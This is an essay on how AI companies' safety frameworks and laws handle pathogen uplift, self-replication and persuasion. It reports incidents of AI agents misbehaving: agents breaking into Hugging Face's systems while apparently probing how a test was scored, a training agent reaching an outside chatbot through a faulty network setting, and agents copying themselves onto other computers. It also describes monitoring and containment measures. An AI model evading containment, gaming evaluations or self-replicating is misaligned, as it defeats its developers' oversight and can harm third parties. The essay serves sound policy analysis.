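Both companies now treat their best models as past the lower threshold. OpenAI first did so in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the lower of its two levels (*ChatGPT agent System Card*). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol got the same rating in November 2026. Mowshowitz doubted that either model deserved the higher rating, "Critical", but wasn't confident.

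The evidence about the higher threshold combines tests and expert opinion. OpenAI asked two leading specialists in pandemic science to assess whether GPT-6.2 Astra would produce dangerous new ideas. They concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts creatively, according to passages quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). OpenAI also commissioned a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone. OpenAI has not decided what result would be worrying, so the score can't yet affect the verdict.

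Anthropic has become less sure of its own conclusions. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the higher threshold, but conceded that on a very literal reading, that model and many others already had, because they make expert teams more productive. Anthropic instead took the threshold to mean a major change in what such a team could do, comparable to having constant access to a world-leading expert. This interpretation is sensible, since a good search engine might meet the literal one. But Anthropic settled on it while judging its own model, and setting a threshold in advance is supposed to prevent that.

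In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion but described it as much less clear than for previous models. In September, Anthropic again placed its newest models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, below the higher threshold, with some uncertainty. An outside review by MCNAIR called for larger trials with people and independent assessment.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, are one model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of the higher threshold. According to the system card passages in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Like its predecessors, the model overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

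Graders in the same trial estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 in 16 hours, or about two working days, would take 15 working days without it. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days, so the estimated speedup rose from about four times to more than seven. In the two scenarios tested, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said that they couldn't have finished in the time without the model. Nobody checked these estimates and opinions by doing the work without the model. They suggest that models are getting much better at speeding up experts' work but remain poor judges of which plans would succeed.

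Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is reassuring only if people know whether 4 or 8 would have been too high. Mowshowitz also doubted that such testing would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

### Why paper and laboratory disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that AI more than tripled novices' accuracy, while Active Site found at best a modest effect. Both studies mainly used models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models don't explain the difference. Safeguards don't explain it either, because Active Site's laboratory group was the one with the safety filters turned off. Chance alone probably doesn't explain it, since Active Site's pooled estimate makes an average effect above 2.6 times unlikely.

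The main reason models have helped novices more on written tasks than in the laboratory is probably that a model can do a written task by itself. A novice who copies the model's answer gets the same score as the model, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the model's instructions.

Bad advice also does more damage in a laboratory than on a written exam, where a wrong answer loses one mark. In the laboratory, it can delay a step, and everything that depends on it, by days. Participants in the AI group asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

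Experts also write the exam questions in precise technical language and include whatever information the answer requires. Hong and colleagues suggest that exam scores are therefore a better measure of how useful a model would be to an expert than to a beginner.

Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, which would explain YouTube's popularity with both groups. People who used the models more did no better on the first core task. That could mean the models weren't much use, or that people who were struggling asked for more help. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers randomly assigned access to AI but not how much people used it.

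### What 2025 models can tell us about late 2026

Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. The case for caution is stronger now, because the models in the trial are more than a year old and several newer generations have been released.

Rising scores on the virology test suggest that newer models would give novices bad advice less often. People are also getting more practice with AI, but a better chatbot doesn't improve anyone's manual skill or give them an expert's judgement.

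It's hard to know how these would balance out. A trial with late-2026 models might find a large effect if bad advice was the main thing holding the AI group back, but little more than the first trial did if the main obstacle was manual skill and judgement. The reviews of participants' notes and conversations give some support to the idea that bad advice was the main obstacle, but nobody has measured how many of the failures better advice would have prevented.

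The expert trials used newer models and found clear gains, but only on written tasks, where novices in 2025 also did well. No published trial has yet measured how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory.

The internet-only group remains the most useful part of the 2025 trial. Its 6.6% success rate doesn't depend on any AI model, so researchers could repeat the same tasks with new models and compare the results. The METR post gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. With that gain, about 22% of novices would succeed with AI. A new trial of the same size would have roughly an 86% chance of detecting a gain that large, but it could miss a smaller one.

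## How company policies and laws treat the three capabilities

Help with biological weapons is the only one of the three capabilities for which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a firm threshold. All three companies have dropped their thresholds for self-replication. For persuasion, Google DeepMind has a threshold it calls exploratory, while OpenAI and Anthropic have none. The European Union's rules cover all three capabilities. California's and New York's laws cover biological weapons, cover self-replication only in some circumstances, and don't cover persuasion.

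| Policy or law | Pathogens | Self-replication | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Two thresholds | Research category, no threshold | Outside the framework |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4, July 2026 | Two thresholds | No threshold of its own | No threshold of its own |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, 2026 | Threshold | No threshold of its own | Exploratory threshold |
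| EU code of practice, 2025 | Named risk | Named as a source of loss of control | Named risk, as harmful manipulation |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Named risk | Only if a model evades control and could cause a catastrophe | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Not covered |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 | Named risk | Named risk | Named risk |

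### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tests most closely for what it calls tracked categories. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
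2. Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches that level of harm.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help towards creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the work itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development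 until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

The High threshold also compares the model with the tools of 2021, a fixed baseline that rivals' releases can't raise.

OpenAI has no threshold for autonomous replication, and the only response it lists is to make replication a tracked category. The nearest thing to a safeguard is a report, required for any model that reaches High in a tracked category, on how the company would stop the model from causing severe harm on its own. OpenAI has treated its best models as High in biology since July 2025, so each of them should have such a report, regardless of its ability to replicate.

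OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm but not addressing each criterion. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. It also supports technical standards and state laws for labelling AI-made content. Labels may help people who come across a fake photograph, but they would do little in the conversations researchers have tested, where people often knew they were talking with a machine and changed their minds anyway.

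Critics disagreed about where the framework was weakest. Zvi Mowshowitz objected most to its treatment of replication. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. The post also described biological misuse as a fairly low-stakes problem for models that stay on a company's servers, since small incidents would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for pandemics, because the first successful misuse of a pathogen could be catastrophic and withdrawing the model wouldn't stop an outbreak.

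The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do this, OpenAI must publicly admit what it is doing, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

### What became of the rewrite

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to go beyond the framework because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

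According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The old text was still in force on 1 September, when OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a goal and said that a framework for the new practices was still in preparation. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles a model from training to release.

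By early December OpenAI had not published a replacement for the April 2025 framework, so the rewrite had not yet added a threshold for replication, brought persuasion back or changed the biological thresholds.

OpenAI has changed how it contains its models, which matters for self-replication. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the safety measures OpenAI published in November. OpenAI now trains frontier models without a connection to the internet. If its monitoring detects that a model has got online, the work stops automatically. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, using a central system that doesn't depend on each researcher's code. A model has to pass one safety review before employees can use it outside the sealed environment, and another before the public can use it.

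An incident on 20 September gives some idea of how well this works. An agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the task ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

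OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company is clearly worried about models escaping if it devotes this much computing power to monitoring, whatever category it puts replication in. But these measures apply only to OpenAI's own computers, and the company can loosen them whenever it likes.

### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

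Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons from "novel" ones. A model crosses the non-novel threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it.

Anthropic considers the second threshold crossed if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model to develop a new weapon capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19. The weapon must be one that would require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if the team had only the best AI models of 2023, so this baseline is also fixed.

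Anthropic revised the second threshold in May, in version 3.3 (Anthropic, 2026). The current wording is close to the interpretation Anthropic used to assess Claude Mythos Preview, so that interpretation seems to have become the rule for later models.

For models past the first threshold, Anthropic promises to keep its current protections or better ones. These include filters on dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security against theft of the weights. For models past the second threshold, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat early.

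The more demanding standard is that a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to succeed. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but doesn't commit to meeting it alone. This is a large change from 2023, when the company held that another developer's dangerous model would not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable, and committed to safeguards whatever its rivals did. Since version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, it has argued that if careful developers pause while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

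The argument has some merit, since one company's pause wouldn't stop the others, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic has made the argument somewhat harder for itself to use. If it justifies going ahead mainly by comparing itself with its rivals, it has to publish the comparison. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve the decision.

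The policy's other two thresholds concern models that might sabotage important work and models that automate research. A model trying to copy itself out of the company could come under the sabotage threshold, but only if this might make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Manipulation comes up only as a warning sign, because a developer may need evidence that its models aren't inclined to manipulate users. Anthropic leaves other social harms to its usage rules and separate research.

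Anthropic has published five versions of the policy since February, and it checks its own compliance. In October 2024 it admitted several lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It deserves credit for admitting the lapses, but outsiders had no way to check its judgement of the risk.

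### How replication lost its thresholds

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, had a threshold close to a definition of autonomous self-replication. It covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped that threshold in February 2025 and added thresholds for the kind of reasoning a model would need to undermine human control. Its September 2025 version kept a threshold for weapons of mass destruction, which a model would reach if its help would let people with low to medium resources cause harm on a severe scale. That version also introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation.

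Within about three years, each of the three companies dropped its threshold covering replication. All three now have thresholds for automated AI research instead. Anthropic's reasons are that models are probably strongest in this field, that the field is easier to assess than others, and that faster AI research could quickly bring all the other dangers.

Anthropic's own experiments with household devices suggest that a threshold for AI research would not catch every model that could self-replicate. A model good enough to do AI research by itself could probably manage most of the steps of replication, but the experiments concern models far too weak to replace a research team and small enough to run on cheap hardware. If such a model learned to spread, it would do so without having reached any company's research threshold.

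### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law. Since August 2025 it has placed extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries that risk. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

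The EU law lists dangerous capabilities in a recital, not in the articles that create these duties. A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duties of its own. This one mentions lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons, models that make copies of themselves, and disinformation that threatens democratic values.

The safety chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They also agree to use qualified, independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none.

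Under the code, a signatory must report a serious security breach within five days of learning of it. This deadline is relevant to replication because such breaches include a model copying out its own weights.

Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The Act's duties still apply to all four, and a company that hasn't signed has to show some other way that it complies.

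Since February 2025, the Act has also made it illegal in the EU to offer or use an AI system that materially distorts people's behaviour through purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers what a product does, not what a model could do, so it doesn't require a persuasion test before release. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that openly argues for one side with true facts, however many people it persuades.

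#### How OpenAI meets the code

The code has brought persuasion back into OpenAI's formal documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the new laws. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new framework covers harmful manipulation, including election interference and influence operations. It sets three capability levels each for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it describes the company's approach as exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring for misuse after release addresses most manipulation better than testing a model beforehand.

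This has some merit, since so much depends on a chatbot's audience. But while monitoring can catch customers who misuse the product, it is unlikely to reveal that the company itself has biased it.

Coverage of replication is little better. OpenAI's description of loss of control closely follows the code's and mentions self-improvement and deception, but not self-replication. The closest match is an example under the highest level, a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI also calls its levels for loss of control exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

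#### The Commission's new powers

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

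This is the only power in these laws to make a developer accept a tester it hasn't chosen. It comes close to what Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked for, but they wanted auditors present from the start of development, whereas the Commission uses this power when it has questions about a particular model.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A law based on computing power can miss a dangerous model that was trained efficiently, and this becomes more likely as training methods improve.

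The law covers the risk of a catastrophic incident, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident also has to involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Expert-level help with a pandemic pathogen meets the first of these conditions, while swaying an election meets none. A self-replicating model might meet the second or third, but the law would cover it only if the copies could do harm on that scale.

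California's damage threshold is $1 billion, while the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "hundreds of billions" of dollars, at least a hundred times higher. The new laws therefore require OpenAI to consider smaller disasters than it had chosen to.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and to follow it, but it doesn't prescribe any tests. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a company's promises legally binding, which is a clever way to regulate a technology that changes faster than legislators can write rules. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less and to word their commitments vaguely, so that they are harder to break.

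How well the approach works therefore depends on what the frameworks contain. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from other high-risk industries. They made the comparison because legislators increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account, although it was unclear what the companies had committed to do. OpenAI, for example, has two frameworks, and the one it wrote for California sets no level of manipulation at which the company must act.

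Companies must also publish a report with each new frontier model and disclose in it how much they used outside evaluators, though they don't have to use any. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if lives are in imminent danger.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The legislature's original bill would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a version without that ban, much closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation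 and $3 million for later ones.

### Four duties that are easy to confuse

A policy or law can require a company to test a model without requiring it to share the results, let outsiders check them or hold the model back. The rules differ most on outside checks and holding models back.

| Rule | Test | Report | Admit outside testers | Withhold a model | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Serious incidents | If the Commission demands it | If the Commission orders it | Yes |
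| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes, to the Commission | Yes, with exceptions | If the company finds the risk unacceptable | Only by signing up |
| SB 53 | As the company's own framework provides | Yes | No, but must disclose how far it used them | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act | As the company's own framework provides | Yes, incidents within 72 hours | No | No | From January 2027 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, for tracked categories | Yes, in public | If OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Until safeguards are sufficient | No |
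| Anthropic's policy | Yes | Yes, every three to six months | Reviewers of its reports, in some cases | Only in limited circumstances | No |

No law in the table automatically keeps a model off the market for reaching a certain level of capability. In the EU, the Commission would have to intervene, and in California, a company only has to follow its own framework.

OpenAI's promise to withhold a model is firmer than Anthropic's, at least on paper, because it applies to every High or Critical model. Anthropic commits in advance to delaying a model mainly when it could automate AI research and no competitor is close behind, though the company can still choose to pause at other times.

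Anthropic's rule on outside review has a similar gap. The policy requires a review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research *and* the company has removed important information from the public report. A model could cross both biological thresholds without triggering a required review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at any time. Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and publish their disagreements, but they don't necessarily get to test the model.

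OpenAI's practice may now be better than its written commitment. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI arranges outside testing if it thinks a model warrants it and a suitable tester is available. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now describes third-party testing as part of preparing to release its most capable models.

### Voluntary arrangements

The American federal government relies on agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had also agreed to set up internal safety teams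 by then. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. The commitments are voluntary, and an audit of internal controls need not include testing a model's capabilities.

Government testers also depend on the companies' consent, because neither the UK's AI Security Institute nor America's CAISI has the legal power to demand access to a model. The British institute covers the three capabilities more evenly than most of the laws do. It built the *RepliBench* tests, co-ran the largest persuasion study and works with developers on biological safeguards. It can publish what it learns and advise a company to delay a release, but it can't order a delay.

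A Chinese national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and updated it a year later. The framework warns that AI could make it easier for non-experts to obtain biological weapons, that AI systems might acquire resources and replicate themselves, and that people could use AI to manipulate public opinion. It is guidance and sets no threshold for any of these dangers.

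China's binding rules put persuasion first, the reverse of the American order. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The assessment mainly helps the state control what people read. It can't serve as a model for a neutral test of manipulation, because a chatbot that persuaded millions of people of the government's views would presumably pass.

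### The legal response to the July break-in

The agents' attack on Hugging Face has become the first serious test of these laws. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

SB 53's reporting rules do not clearly cover the break-in. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in caused none of these. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether this applies to agents that were trying to find out how a test was scored.

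The European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests. OpenAI's incident strengthens their argument, since the main model involved was internal and the company had no plans to release it. However, the agents did their damage on another company's real systems, and it would be odd for an exemption meant for laboratory work to cover that.

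Whether the EU's exemption covers training matters most for self-replication. Pathogen and persuasion risks usually begin when customers get access to a model, and by then the EU's rules clearly apply. But a model could copy itself out of a company's computers during training, months before any release. If the exemption covers that period, the EU's rules on self-replication would start to apply only after the model's best chance to escape.

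## The argument for regulatory attention, premise by premise

Whether governments should go further than these laws depends on an argument that runs through the 2024 *Science* paper. Bengio and colleagues don't set it out as a list, but it amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each capability could cause severe harm that is hard to reverse.
2. A capability can appear in a general-purpose model without anyone intending it, and people may notice it only after release.
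3. Tests can give useful warning.
4. Developers, left alone, will test too little or judge themselves too kindly.

Regulators should therefore require developers to test for these capabilities and to let outsiders take part.

The premises have to hold for the same capability. If pathogen uplift were the only capability that was dangerous enough, and persuasion were the only one that developers neglected, the argument would fail for both.

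### Is the harm severe and hard to reverse?

A pandemic would be severe, so the dispute is over whether a chatbot makes one more likely. In 2024 Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published research and concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". They argued that information is only an early step towards an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. No study had linked better information to success at the later steps. The evidence was thin on both sides. They found four relevant studies of chatbots, three of which used the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. The fourth had at most a dozen students and did not compare chatbots with the internet alone.

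How reassuring this is depends on which obstacle a model helps an attacker overcome. Suppose an attacker faces four obstacles and has a 10% chance of getting past each, for an overall chance of 1 in 10,000. A model that raises one of those chances to 50% makes the attack five times as likely to succeed, even if the other three obstacles stay just as hard. But if the attacker already had a 90% chance of finding the necessary information, even a perfect source of information would raise the overall chance by only about a ninth.

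In 2024 models mostly supplied information, and a lack of information was probably the easiest obstacle to overcome. They now beat experts on written questions about practical laboratory problems, so they may help with a harder obstacle. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It said it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but that these tests alone didn't make a strong argument that it was high. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic that the company had seen concerning results in uplift trials and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). The blocked attempts suggest that some people are trying, but they don't show that anyone would have succeeded. The physical obstacles are still the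 best reason to think the risk is small.

The two papers also disagree about the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, while Bengio and colleagues hold that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. The second rule is better when a harm is irreversible and the precaution imposes little burden. Testing imposes a fairly small burden, but halting development would need much stronger evidence because it imposes a large one.

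Self-replication meets the premise only in part, because copying alone does little harm and the world has coped with decades of computer worms that spread and evade detection. But copies of a model could do anything the model can do, which may be a great deal. So replication makes other dangers harder to reverse, and its severity depends on what those dangers are.

Persuasion much less clearly belongs in the same class. People can change their minds back, rival campaigns can respond, and in experiments more than half of the effect was often gone within about a month. Regulating persuasion is also dangerous, because a government that decides which chatbots are too persuasive about politics gains influence over political speech, and some governments would use that influence.

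The best reply is that the results of persuasion can outlast the beliefs it creates. Voters can't take back an election when a chatbot's influence wears off. Bengio and colleagues worry particularly about "customized mass manipulation" in the hands of a few powerful actors, and about AI systems that win people's trust and influence key decision-makers for other ends. A dominant assistant with a hidden political agenda would fit that description. Consumer-protection and election law seem better suited to cases outside it, such as a charity's chatbot or a shop's sales assistant. Persuasion therefore meets the premise in a few extreme cases, and the one long experiment that resembled such a case found little effect.

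### Do dangerous abilities arrive unplanned?

Much of the argument about this premise depends on the meaning of "emergent", which researchers use in two ways. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) explains that some mean a sudden jump in a score as models get bigger, while others mean any ability that a model wasn't explicitly trained to have, even if the ability appeared gradually.

The dispute about sudden jumps began with a 2022 paper by Wei and others. It listed tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic and answering questions in Persian, on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved rapidly. According to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), Ganguli and others argued in 2022 that dangerous capabilities might appear just as suddenly. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that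 many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses the scoring effect as a formula. If Zₛ is the underlying quality of an answer from a model of size s, and τ is the pass mark, a pass/fail test reports only

Aₛ = P(Zₛ > τ),

which is the probability that an answer clears the mark. As an invented example, suppose that the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that the pass mark is 3, and that each tenfold increase in computing power raises the average quality by 1.

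| Computing power | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Pass rate | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% |

Quality rises by the same amount each time, but the pass rate barely changes at first and then rises sharply. Over fifty attempts, the model with an average quality of 1 would have nearly a one-in-three chance of never passing, and a tester who saw no passes might conclude that it lacked the ability.

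Some jumps seem to survive this objection. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and others, who compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On certain tasks, ability appeared once the loss fell below some level, even with continuous scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. However, that study used small models, and a shift in vocabulary is very different from a dangerous ability. In October 2026 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested. Most likely, some jumps are real and others come from the scoring, depending on the task and how the model was trained.

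Even if the scoring explanation is right, a smooth rise in skill can cause a sudden rise in danger, because real harm often depends on crossing a threshold. A copy of a model either runs or it doesn't, and a single fatal fault is enough to make a laboratory plan fail. Testers may see the danger coming if they track the underlying quality of a model's work rather than only its pass rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends varying the wording of questions and looking at easy and hard ones separately, because mixing them can create an apparent jump.

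Developers take the possibility seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limits of its argument that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

But an ability can fit the premise without appearing suddenly, as long as nobody planned it or noticed it in time. Self-replication fits well because companies deliberately train models to write software and operate computers, and replication uses the same skills. Persuasion fits too, because an update can make a model more or less persuasive without anyone intending it, as the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests.

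The argument applies less well to pathogens, because companies want their models to be good at biology and the dangerous ability is largely the useful one applied to harmful ends. Peppin and colleagues recommended focusing on models built or trained specifically for biology rather than on all general-purpose models. That was reasonable advice in 2024, but general-purpose models have since outscored expert virologists, so a regulator who followed it now would miss some of the most capable systems.

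Bengio and colleagues wrote that people often discover new capabilities only after release. This part of the argument has held up worst, because the biggest surprise of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in, came from agents in OpenAI's own testing. The break-in strengthens the case for giving outsiders access from the start of development.

### How useful is the warning?

Good evidence that a risk is low can fall well short of proof. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't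 confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Examples missing from the public report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto it. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change during its checks.

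If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough, judging its safety depends on measuring its capability correctly, and this is getting harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but the tasks weren't hard enough to provide one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though it based this partly on background trends and information from Anthropic. These tests covered software and research, so they provide little direct evidence about pathogens or persuasion. Biology has the same problem, though, because its quick tests no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

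Anthropic's experience with biology is the best argument against the premise. The company had expected its thresholds to be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, but found them "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. The laboratory trial it supported took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic admits that its uncertainty made its case to outsiders weak.

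Even so, an ambiguous warning led Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards in May 2025 without knowing whether they were necessary, and the company says the burden was reasonable. A rule that applies only once tests prove a model is dangerous will hardly ever apply. Regulators could instead write a rule that applies once a developer can no longer show that its model is safe. Today's tests are good enough to trigger such a rule, although it will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

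The premise is strongest for self-replication. *RepliBench* reported in April 2025 that models could do many of the separate tasks that self-replication requires. Regulators who read it had 13 months to prepare before Palisade Research's agents were breaking into deliberately vulnerable computers and leaving working copies of themselves there.

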